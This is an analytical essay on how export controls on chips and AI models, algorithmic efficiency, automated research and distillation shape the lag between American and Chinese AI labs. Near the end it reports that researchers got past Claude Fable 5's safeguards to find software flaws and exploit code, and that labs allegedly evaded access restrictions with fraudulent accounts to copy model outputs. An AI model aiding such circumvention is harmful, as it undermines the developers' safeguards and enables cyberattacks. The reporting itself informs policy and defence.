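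A larger doubt is whether horizons on test tasks reflect how AI performs on real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from Epoch AI's index with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI in their jobs. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's, and OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation implied. If horizons on real work lengthen more slowly, the same cut in compute growth delays progress on that work by more years.

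### Compute or labour

The proportional result assumes that compute, not labour, limits research. The equation for algorithms includes only experiment compute, so hiring more researchers or having AI systems do their work has no effect. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own software faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips.

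They also tried a version in which research needs both inputs:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × (E^(1−α) × L^α)^λ

L is research labour, and α is its share. Using earlier estimates for OpenAI, they set α at 0.67 and λ/β at 0.95, with staff growing by a factor of 1.6 a year. Halving the growth of compute then reduces horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The change is small even though labour has the larger share, because staff grow much more slowly than compute and so contribute little to growth. Compute also has a direct effect through training, regardless of who does the research.

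That conclusion depends on the figure of 1.6, which is based on the number of people. If AI did enough of the work, effective research labour might instead grow tenfold a year. With the same coefficients and research compute growing fourfold a year, halving the growth of compute would then reduce horizon growth by only about 28%. But AI workers also need chips, so if a control reduces the number a lab can run, labour growth falls along with compute growth, and the effect moves back towards 50%.

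The newest evidence doesn't settle which case applies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* tentatively attributes most of a recent acceleration at the company to AI assistance. Tadepalli (2026) replies in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that AI assistance accounts for less than half of it once growth in research compute is counted.

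### A one-off cut and a cut in growth

A control can remove a fixed share of a country's chips or slow the growth of its chip supply. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, a one-time loss of 90% of research compute, with growth then continuing as before, makes the next models' horizons about 2.8 times shorter than they would have been. The gap then widens because having fewer experiments slows algorithmic progress, until horizons are about 7.7 times shorter. After that, the gap stays constant and horizons double as often as before. If compute growth slows instead, the gap keeps widening for as long as the slower growth lasts.

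*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models international agreements to restrain AI, helps show how compute affects the timing of later capabilities. In its model, the pace of progress at a given level of capability is proportional to the square root of research compute, so four times the compute doubles the pace. Compute doubles every six months. The time needed to reach a milestone therefore depends on the square root of compute, summed over time. The table applies this model to two reductions in compute. In the first, compute falls to a quarter of its starting level and then grows as before. In the second, compute keeps its starting level but doubles only every twelve months.

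| Time to the milestone without a cut | Delay from losing three quarters of compute once | Delay from halving the growth of compute |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 7.0 months | 2.0 months |
| 24 months | 9.7 months | 7.7 months |
| 36 months | 10.9 months | 16.1 months |
| 48 months | 11.4 months | 26.1 months |

The one-off cut delays milestones by at most twelve months, the time compute takes to quadruple. The delay from slower growth has no upper limit, but it starts small and exceeds the delay from the one-off cut only for milestones more than about 28 months away. The chips a country has now therefore matter more if the decisive advances are expected within two years, while the number it can add each year matters more if they are expected in the 2030s.

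A developer can soften a one-off cut in compute by shrinking its experiments instead of its final training runs. Suppose that λ/β is 0.95, that final training runs take a tenth of a lab's research compute, as in one version of Whitfill and colleagues' forecast, and that the lab loses half its compute. If it halves everything, its effective compute eventually ends up 3.9 times lower than it would have been. If it keeps its training runs at full size and cuts only experiments, its effective compute ends up 2.2 times lower. A follower that can borrow other labs' methods loses even less. Assuming that training and experiments shrink together therefore probably exaggerates the harm from a sudden shortage.

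The November 2026 rule on remote access would mostly cut Chinese companies' compute once, because it can take away chips they already rent. Controls on high-bandwidth memory and lithography slow the growth of their compute. In Epoch AI's production model, Nvidia's output grows about fourfold between 2026 and 2028, while Huawei's barely rises. If Chinese developers had only Huawei's chips and American developers only Nvidia's, the ratio of American to Chinese new compute would roughly double every year. With shared algorithms improving 3.5-fold a year, China's lag would lengthen by about four months a year.

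## Whether better algorithms can make up for missing chips

A lab with a tenth of its rival's compute could match that rival by making its methods ten times as efficient, as long as the rival didn't adopt the same methods. People who think this is realistic usually point to DeepSeek. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, the final training run of DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million GPU-hours on H800 chips, while Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took about 31 million on H100s. DeepSeek saved compute with lower-precision arithmetic and a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the model processes each token.

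Those figures cover only the final runs, not the experiments that led to the methods. Whether other labs can repeat DeepSeek's success depends on how much compute it takes to develop such methods, and on whether those methods help a small lab as much as a large one.

### What it takes to invent a method

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimated how much compute researchers used to develop the methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Both were among the best open models at release, and their developers described the training in detail. Barnett listed 36 innovations in pre-training, the main training run on large amounts of text, from the papers on these models and their predecessors. A technique counted only if one of the models used it, regardless of how often other researchers had cited it.

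For each innovation, Barnett estimated the total training compute of all the models in the original paper, including those trained only for comparison. He also noted the combined peak speed of the chips. The table gives some of his compute estimates and how long 100 H100s would take to perform that much computation at 40% of their peak speed.

| Innovation | Year | Compute in the original experiments (FLOP) | Time on 100 H100s |
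|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | 17 minutes |
| FlashAttention, a faster way to run part of the Transformer | 2022 | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 4 hours |
| Chinchilla rule for balancing model size and data | 2022 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 31 days |
| DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design | 2024 | 1.2 × 10²³ | 35 days |
| Training a model to predict several tokens at once | 2024 | 3.9 × 10²³ | 113 days |

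Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no training compute. They are mostly faster ways of doing the same calculation, so researchers don't have to train a whole model to test them. But the tests may need many chips for a short time. ZeRO, for example, divides the memory needed for training among many chips, and its developers tested it on hardware about as fast as 50 H100s.

Barnett then asked how many of the innovations researchers could have developed under a compute cap. Limiting them to the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have ruled out about half, as would limiting them to eight H100s. He concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival countries, which probably have enough hardware already.

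Chip limits seem unlikely to keep a large Chinese developer from making algorithmic innovations like those on Barnett's list. The most compute-intensive one would take 1,000 H100s only 11 days, and ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies had access to about 2.8 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. There is less evidence that innovation would continue under a cap on every research group. The innovations that fit under the GPT-2 cap are mostly from before 2023, and seven of the eight from 2024 each took more than 6 × 10²² FLOP, far above the cap. The evidence for a cap of eight H100s is weaker still, because Barnett had no hardware figures for any of the eight 2024 innovations.

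The compute used to develop each innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year, excluding nine innovations that used almost none. If that growth continues, the median compute will reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028, and the median hardware will be equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. Barnett accepts that capping compute and hardware at those levels might slow progress, but the caps would be 10 to 100 times below what frontier training used in 2025.

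The larger problem is that papers report successes. Barnett's totals leave out failed experiments and most later tests at larger scale, so he treats them as lower bounds on the compute used. DeepSeek developed five of the innovations on the list, and the published experiments for those five add up to about 5.4 × 10²³ FLOP. That is roughly a seventh of the compute for DeepSeek-V3's final training run, if the chips ran at 40% of peak speed. But Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) finds that two other Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), spend much more on experiments than on final runs. If DeepSeek is like them, its papers report only a small part of the compute it used to develop its innovations.

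Barnett's list also excludes post-training, where reasoning models made most of their gains, and unpublished work from closed labs. He could be overstating the need for chips, because most of the researchers on his list had plenty of compute. With less, they might have run smaller experiments and dropped unpromising ones sooner.

### Does scarcity make labs more inventive?

A lab that is short of compute has more reason to try risky methods that might save compute than a frontier lab does, because a failed training run costs the frontier lab far more. Epoch AI accepts this argument but expects labs with more compute to innovate faster overall. They can run more experiments and pay researchers more. Junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. OpenAI and Google, which have always had plenty of compute, developed modern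 Transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models.

That record doesn't show how much was due to compute, because the same companies also had many of the best researchers. DeepSeek's innovations show that a lab can invent despite a chip shortage, but not that the shortage speeds up invention, since nobody knows what DeepSeek would have invented with ten times as many chips. Whitfill and colleagues assume in their slowdown model that fewer experiments mean slower progress. Barnett's data don't contradict this, because they show that a lab short of chips can invent useful methods but don't measure how quickly it does so.

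### Methods that pay off at scale

Barnett counts each innovation once, but some matter far more than others. To estimate what individual methods contribute, Gundlach and colleagues removed or replaced one component of a small Transformer at a time in the revised version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same prediction error. Most components made less than a twofold difference. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying them together, along with the gain from replacing the older LSTM design, gives a predicted improvement of 21.7-fold, but the measured total was 7.9-fold.

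Extrapolating from small experiments to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they take as the compute of a notable model in 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of 3,360 times over an LSTM. It breaks down as follows:

352 (Transformer) × 3.7 (Chinchilla rule) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,360

The Transformer and the Chinchilla rule, the two methods whose benefits grow with compute, account for 88% of this gain on a logarithmic scale. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain from algorithms might be only 20-fold. On average between the two scales, the gain grows about 2.3-fold with each tenfold increase in compute.

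To see what this could mean for competition, suppose someone publishes a method that doubles efficiency at 10²⁴ FLOP, and that its benefit doubles with every tenfold increase in compute.

| Lab | Compute per run (FLOP) | Gain from the method | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 10²⁵ | 4 times | 4 × 10²⁵ |
| Follower | 10²⁴ | 2 times | 2 × 10²⁴ |
| University group | 10²² | 0.5 times | 5 × 10²¹ |

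The follower benefits, but its gap to the leader grows from ten times to twenty. The university group finds that the method halves its efficiency, so it drops the method. If that group had invented the method, it might never have published it. The opposite mistake, trusting a method that works only at small scale, is also common. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale but fail at large scale. A lab that can't run large tests will make both mistakes more often.

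The historical growth in gains doesn't apply directly to today's gap between American and Chinese labs, because both already use Transformers. Transformers with a mixture of experts improve by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM as compute grows. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the gain over an ordinary Transformer is a factor of two that doesn't grow from year to year. The gap would widen only if the next important methods also worked better at scale.

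Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives some reasons to expect that better algorithms help more at larger scale. Two later studies found that the benefit of mixture-of-experts models grows with compute, though their estimates differ, with one finding a benefit of 7 times at 10²² FLOP and the other 20 times at only 10²⁰. Reinforcement learning for reasoning probably also needs a large model, since training can only reward a model for solving problems if it already solves some of them. But filtering the training data may help small runs and harm very large ones. If better data drive most of the progress, as Epoch AI suspects, a lab with skilled people and fewer chips has a better chance of keeping up.

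Few studies have directly tested whether better algorithms can make up for missing chips. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) argues that controls could meaningfully slow development if new methods need matching amounts of compute, and would do much less otherwise. Epoch AI's essay on that work classes DeepSeek's most effective innovations as dependent on compute. A reader commenting on *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* objected that the experiments had tested only one technique, a memory-saving method called multi-query attention. The reader still expected that cutting the supply of compute would substantially slow algorithmic research.

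Developers with a fixed amount of compute also benefit less from methods whose gains grow with scale. Using the earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' figures, Forethought compares a developer that kept up with the growth in frontier compute from 2017 to 2025 with one that stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. The first developer's efficiency rose 21,400-fold, doubling every 7 months, while the second's rose 155-fold, doubling every 13 months. Over four years, efficiency would rise 116-fold at the faster rate and 13-fold at the slower one. A strict compute cap would therefore hold capabilities back for longer than the usual estimates of algorithmic progress suggest. Future progress under a cap may be slower still, because most of the 155-fold gain came from the Transformer, and there may not be another invention of that size.

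### Wider access and a higher frontier

A new method that helped every lab by the same factor would not close the gap between them. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why by separating two effects of better efficiency, a distinction adapted from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker et al., 2020). The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance, which also benefits the developer with the largest budget.

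Pilz and colleagues write performance as a function of spending:

p = f(i)

where i is the money spent on training compute. The function f combines the price of compute with the efficiency of the algorithms, and both improve over time. On a graph with spending along the bottom, improvement moves the curve to the left for anyone aiming at a fixed performance, and upwards for anyone with a fixed budget.

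The access effect can be very large. Training a model to recognise 93% of the images in a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Pilz and colleagues imagine a large investor, a medium-sized company and an individual who all want the same new capability. They get it in that order, and by the time the individual has it, the large investor has moved on to something better.

Better algorithms undermine some goals of chip controls more than others. If the aim is to deny a country a particular capability, such as finding security flaws in software, the access effect will eventually defeat the controls unless the country's compute falls as fast as efficiency improves. The performance effect helps a leader stay ahead, except on tasks where performance has a ceiling. For example, programs could already read more than 99% of handwritten digits in the early 2000s, so later improvements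 mostly helped others catch up.

Pilz and colleagues first assume that everyone gets new methods at the same time, then drop that assumption. Leading labs hire many of the best researchers and publish less than they used to, which gives them an advantage in efficiency on top of their advantage in chips. For example, OpenAI described GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019 but said almost nothing about GPT-4's in 2023.

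### AI systems that do research

Until recently, human researchers did nearly all the work of inventing new methods, and a country short of chips could still have plenty of researchers. AI is quickly taking on more of this work. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

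IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic arrived at the 26% figure. The company collected about 15,000 tasks from internal records and sorted them into categories. Claude investigated how staff and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the AI's role on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy. None of the work was fully autonomous, but Claude at least collaborated with people in over 90% of it.

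The 26% therefore comes from a model rating how its own company uses models from the same family, and outsiders haven't checked it. It also measures who leads the work, not how much faster the work goes. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic judged that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. The rise since February is still striking, but its importance for chip controls depends on whether these systems can also reduce the number of experiments that research needs.

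In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave AI models eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as selecting training data or making a model resist manipulation. The model under test chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent did the programming every time. Each attempt could use one H100 for up to 40 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same coding agent and budget, and used the best human attempt at each problem as the baseline.

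Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as this baseline (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it reached the same score with less than half the chip time. Among the best models at each date, this ratio doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since. Their final scores, which don't account for how quickly they were reached, have doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no sign of acceleration.

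If the result carried over to frontier research, a lab using such a model could lose half its experiment time and still do as well as the experts. But 40 hours on an H100 is only about 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than a thousandth of what most of the 2024 innovations on Barnett's list took. An AI researcher that chooses small experiments well may still miss methods that work only at scale. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose problems with quick feedback and easily checked results, which much real research lacks.

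### Can research labour replace compute?

How far better researchers can make up for fewer experiments depends on what economists call the elasticity of substitution, σ. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe research effort, F, with a standard formula:

F = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

K is research compute, L is labour and γ is the weight on compute. If σ is above 1, a lab can make up for a shortage of compute by adding enough labour. If σ is below 1, the shortage limits research however many researchers the lab has.

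Suppose compute and labour have equal weights and a lab loses 90% of its research compute. If the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour (σ) is 2.58, the lab can make up for the loss with 2.5 times as many researchers. If σ is 0, compute and labour are useful only in fixed proportions, so no number of researchers is enough.

Whitfill and Wu found roughly those two values. They used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to see how the labs responded when compute became cheaper relative to salaries. When their model uses raw compute as the input, σ is 2.58, because labs bought far more compute per employee as its price fell. When the input is instead the number of experiments near the size of a frontier model, the estimate is −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, because labs kept paying for these experiments even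 as they became more expensive.

We can't tell from the data which of the two versions is right. Whitfill and Wu had only one press report that OpenAI used a third as much compute for research as for training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every lab and year. This assumes that the number of frontier-sized experiments, which the second version depends on, never changed. They admit that this assumption could make the estimate badly wrong.

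The second version still seems to better describe a lab that wants to reach the frontier, because many methods behave differently at scale. Under the same version, though, a lab with a tenth of the compute can run just as many experiments near the size of its own models if those models are also a tenth as large. It could then keep improving small, cheap models at a good pace while falling behind at the frontier.

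### Whether automation favours the side with more chips

Since AI researchers also need chips, Whitfill and Wu count a lab's research labour as its human staff plus the number of AI researchers its chips can run:

L = H + (A × K) ÷ c

Here H is the human staff, A the efficiency of the algorithms, K the compute available for running AI researchers and c the compute each one needs. Suppose two labs each have 1,000 human researchers before automation, and the follower has a tenth of the leader's chips. If the leader can then run 10,000 AI researchers and the follower 1,000, the leader has 11,000 researchers in total and the follower 2,000.

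The advantage in results would be smaller than 5.5 to 1, because researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's efforts. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes this duplication in its model of automated research, so doubling the effort less than doubles the rate of progress. But chips are needed for more than running AI researchers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists compute for experiments and for training as separate possible bottlenecks, and a country under export controls is short of both.

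The quality of the AI models that do the research also matters. Suppose a Chinese lab relies on its own models, which choose experiments as well as the best American models did six months earlier. If efficiency doubles every three months, the recent rate in TasteVal, an American lab using the best American models would get four times as much out of each hour of experiments. If it doubles every 14 months, the older rate, the American lab would get about 1.35 times as much. A tenfold gap in experiment compute would then be equivalent to a gap of about 13 to 40 times. This estimate is rough because TasteVal measures time saved on a single chip, and adding more chips doesn't speed up research in the same way.

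In April 2026, Epoch AI considered the gains from automated research noticeable at most, but expected that within a few years they could widen the capability gap even if the compute gap stayed the same. This seems more likely than not, since the leader would have more and better AI systems doing research. If labour can easily replace compute, a follower with many skilled people would benefit, but less and less as AI does more of the work. The follower's best chance of limiting its disadvantage may be to use the leader's models for its own research, if it can get access to them.

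## Copying from frontier models, and controls on the models themselves

Chip controls don't stop a lab from reproducing its rivals' methods or training its own models on their models' outputs. In April 2026, Epoch AI examined both kinds of copying for labs with about a tenth of the leaders' compute. Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Like any new method, copying narrows the gap between labs only if it helps the smaller lab more than the larger one.

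### Reproducing other labs' methods

Methods spread because researchers change jobs, talk to each other and work out from public hints how a rival's model was built. Knowing that something is possible also encourages others to try it. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several labs produced their own within months. Within seven months, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. The team knew little more than the outline of the design. Its version used about half the compute, but scored 80% on a measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for the original.

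Copying o1's method explains little of the estimated tenfold difference in training compute between o1 and DeepSeek-R1, an early Chinese reasoning model. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and gives a speculative figure of 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. Both figures consist mostly of the compute for the base models, DeepSeek-V3 and (Epoch AI assumes) GPT-4o, which the labs had trained before they added reasoning.

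Epoch AI doubts that reproducing methods can make up for a tenfold compute gap. Even a lab that understood a new model on the day of its release might need three months to train its own, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime. The leading labs also learn methods from others by reading DeepSeek's papers and hiring from smaller labs. Copying methods mostly keeps a follower from falling further behind. It makes the lag formula's assumption of shared algorithms more realistic, but doesn't shrink the compute gap that goes into the formula.

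### Training on a stronger model's answers

Distillation helps the follower more clearly, because a leader has little to learn from a weaker model's answers. In the strict sense, it means training a small model to match the probabilities that a larger one assigns to possible next tokens. People now also use the word for a lab's practice of sending many prompts to another model and training its own on the replies. An outside customer can usually do only the second.

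DeepSeek showed how well distillation can work when it used R1 to improve four of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. The training data came to about 800,000 examples, or 4 billion tokens. Epoch AI compares the results on AIME (a mathematics contest for strong school students), MATH (a set of competition problems) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions):

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
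|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B, distilled | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B, distilled | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B, distilled | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Going from 32 billion parameters to 7 billion lowers the score by only 1.5 points on MATH, but by 13 on GPQA and 17 on AIME. Epoch AI estimates that distillation reduced the pre-training compute needed for a given GPQA score several-fold, and the compute needed for a given MATH score by orders of magnitude. A lab that wants high scores on one narrow test can therefore save far more compute than a lab that wants a generally capable model.

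The evidence on broad ability is thinner. The open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so it reduced the tokens needed by at most a factor of six. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini is probably a distilled model with several times fewer parameters than GPT-5. In direct comparisons, people preferred GPT-5 only 56% of the time, but GPT-5-mini does worse on questions that need a lot of factual knowledge.

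Epoch AI concludes that distillation may cut compute needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold. It admits this is a weak guess, because reductions in tokens and parameters don't convert directly into compute savings. If the saving were threefold, a tenfold compute gap would effectively be 3.3-fold, and the lag formula would give 6.7 months instead of 12.7 at the older growth rates.

A follower can shrink its models only so far through distillation. Epoch AI would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad abilities. Distillation also doesn't replace reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own trial and error. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher whom Epoch AI cites, points out that models usually need a lot of reinforcement learning to reason well in many settings. The follower still has to build the practice tasks and pay for the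 compute.

### What the American labs allege

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese labs of collecting Claude's answers through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The table gives Anthropic's minimum counts and a rough conversion into tokens, using Lambert's suggestion of 10,000 per exchange.

| Lab | Exchanges with Claude | Approximate tokens | Some of the abilities targeted |
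|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5 billion | Reasoning, grading of answers |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 34 billion | Use of tools, programming, computer vision |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130 billion | Programming by agents, use of tools |

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the labs allegedly went through resellers that ran networks of fake accounts, including one network of more than 20,000. Anthropic says it identified the labs from internet addresses and details of the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The same month, according to Just Security, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and were systematically collecting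 its models' outputs. None of the three Chinese companies had responded publicly to Anthropic's allegations when TechInformed reported on them.

DeepSeek's 1.5 billion tokens are less than half of what it used to distil R1 into Qwen, so they are unlikely to explain much of its models' general ability. They may still have been useful, because some of the prompts had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria. A lab can use such grades as the reward in reinforcement learning, so a stronger model can help even with the part of training that distillation doesn't replace. MiniMax's 130 billion tokens are over 30 times as many as DeepSeek used for Qwen, and Lambert thinks a collection of about that size could meaningfully improve a model's post-training.

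Anthropic goes further and says that the Chinese labs' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. Its counts measure how much text the labs collected, but not how much their models improved as a result. Measuring that would require training the same model with and without Claude's answers, which only the accused labs can do. Anthropic also competes with these labs and supports export controls, so it has reasons to attribute their progress to copying.

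Anthropic also argues that distillation strengthens the case for chip controls because copying on this scale takes advanced chips, but it doesn't take many of them. Training a model with 37 billion active parameters, as R1 has, for one pass over 130 billion tokens takes about 2.9 × 10²² FLOP. A hundred H100s could do that in just over eight days at 40% of peak speed. Chip controls can limit a follower's base model and the reinforcement learning that comes after the copying, but they will hardly limit the copying itself.

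The dispute grew in July, when Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Chow (2026) reports in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that Michael Kratsios, the White House's top science and technology official, alleged that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a large scale. According to 华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*, a Chinese news report, Moonshot employee Randy Xia replied that Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, which would have left Moonshot only 15 days to train a frontier model.

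Xia's timeline omits 9 to 12 June, when Fable was also available. A lab can also add another model's answers in the last weeks of training, long after it has trained the base model. But Moonshot had less than three weeks of access to Fable before K3 came out, so Fable can't have contributed much to the earlier stages. Researchers quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) said evidence for the accusation was lacking, and some pointed to K3's own technical innovations. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation on 30 September.

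Outsiders have tried to detect copying by comparing the words and phrases that models overuse. On this evidence, DeepSeek seems to have switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Google Gemini's. Epoch AI isn't sure how much weight to give the method, and has also heard suggestions that Anthropic trained on DeepSeek's outputs.

### Tighter limits on outputs

After the February allegations, Anthropic said it had built software to detect requests that look like distillation, including those that try to draw out a model's step-by-step reasoning. It also tightened checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, which fraudsters had exploited most often, and began sharing technical evidence with other labs and cloud companies.

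In June Anthropic further limited copying by having Fable 5 pass some distillation requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to Hawley in *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its Most Powerful Public AI Model Yet*. When the system catches a request, the copier still gets an answer, but from a weaker model. If the older model is three months behind the newer one, this delays copying by at most about three months. A stricter option is to withhold a model from the public, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. OpenAI did the same temporarily with GPT-5.6, offering it only to vetted partners at the US government's request.

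### From controlling weights to controlling access

The US government first tried to control AI models by restricting exports of their weights, the trained parameters that are all someone with enough chips needs to run a model. It did this through the AI Diffusion Rule, which put the weights of the largest closed models under export control in a new category called 4E091 (Woodward and Rogoyski, *Sovereign by necessity*, 2026). The rule did not cover models whose weights anyone could already download.

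The rule had no direct effect on capabilities, because the government never enforced it, as the Bureau of Industry and Security states in its November 2026 rule on remote access. Even if enforced, a control on weights would not have prevented distillation, which requires only a model's answers. It would mainly have limited where American companies could run their best models and who they could give the weights to.

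Withdrawing the rule left the government's underlying powers in place, notably those in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used those powers to restrict access to a running model. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, this was the first such use, and it went beyond the usual reading of the law, under which a foreigner's remote use of American software had generally not counted as an export.

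### The Mythos and Fable letter

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos has fewer and went only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. Three days later, Anthropic received a government letter about both models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter cited national security but gave no details of the concern.

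It was an "is-informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell a particular company that it needs a licence for something the general rules may not cover. Anthropic now needed a licence before providing either model to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The letter threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans.

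Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later made the reason clearer. It reports that Amazon researchers got around some of Fable's safeguards and had it identify several software flaws. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic says that weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same code. If so, the letter withheld little that foreign attackers didn't already have. This is Anthropic's account of its own product, though researchers at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed that Fable's safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

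On 26 June the department let some US organisations use Mythos again. It also exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for that model. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, ending the requirement after 18 days, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless programming requests more often.

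The government kept some control. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the department could reimpose the restrictions if the company failed to meet its commitments or circumstances changed. In September, Anthropic put an upgraded Fable 5.1 on general sale and limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes Fable 5.1's successor, which is also on general sale.

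In *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), Egan, a former State Department legal adviser, calls the controls "unprecedented". The Council on Foreign Relations sees them as an improvised use of export law by a government that has no statute for regulating AI. Tech Policy Press describes the result as a de facto licensing system, in which officials decide which models are open to the public and which are limited to approved customers. A separate executive order of June 2026 invites but does not require developers to give the government their most advanced models up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners.

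### How withholding a model changes a forecast

A model control can make a follower's lag longer without changing anyone's chips. Suppose a Chinese lab could match a new American model after 13 months using its own compute, or within five months of getting access to the model's answers. It takes whichever route is faster:

lag = min(lag on own compute, time until access + time to copy)

The table shows what happens if the American lab finishes the model and then withholds it.

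| Time the model is withheld | Lag counted from completion | Lag counted from release |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 months | 5 months |
| 1 month | 6 months | 5 months |
| 6 months | 11 months | 5 months |
| 12 months | 13 months | 1 month |

Withholding models lengthens the lag only until copying becomes the slower route. After that, only a larger compute gap or slower spread of methods would lengthen it further. The 13-month limit isn't completely fixed, because a follower may learn less about methods when rivals keep their models secret. Real labs also combine the two routes, which would make the limit less sharp than it is here.

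At these figures, an 18-day suspension like the one in June adds less than three weeks to the lag, and only if the follower has no other good model to copy from. In June a Chinese lab could still query OpenAI's GPT-5.5 if it got around the access rules. A control on one company's model therefore adds little to the lag unless the other leading labs also withhold theirs.

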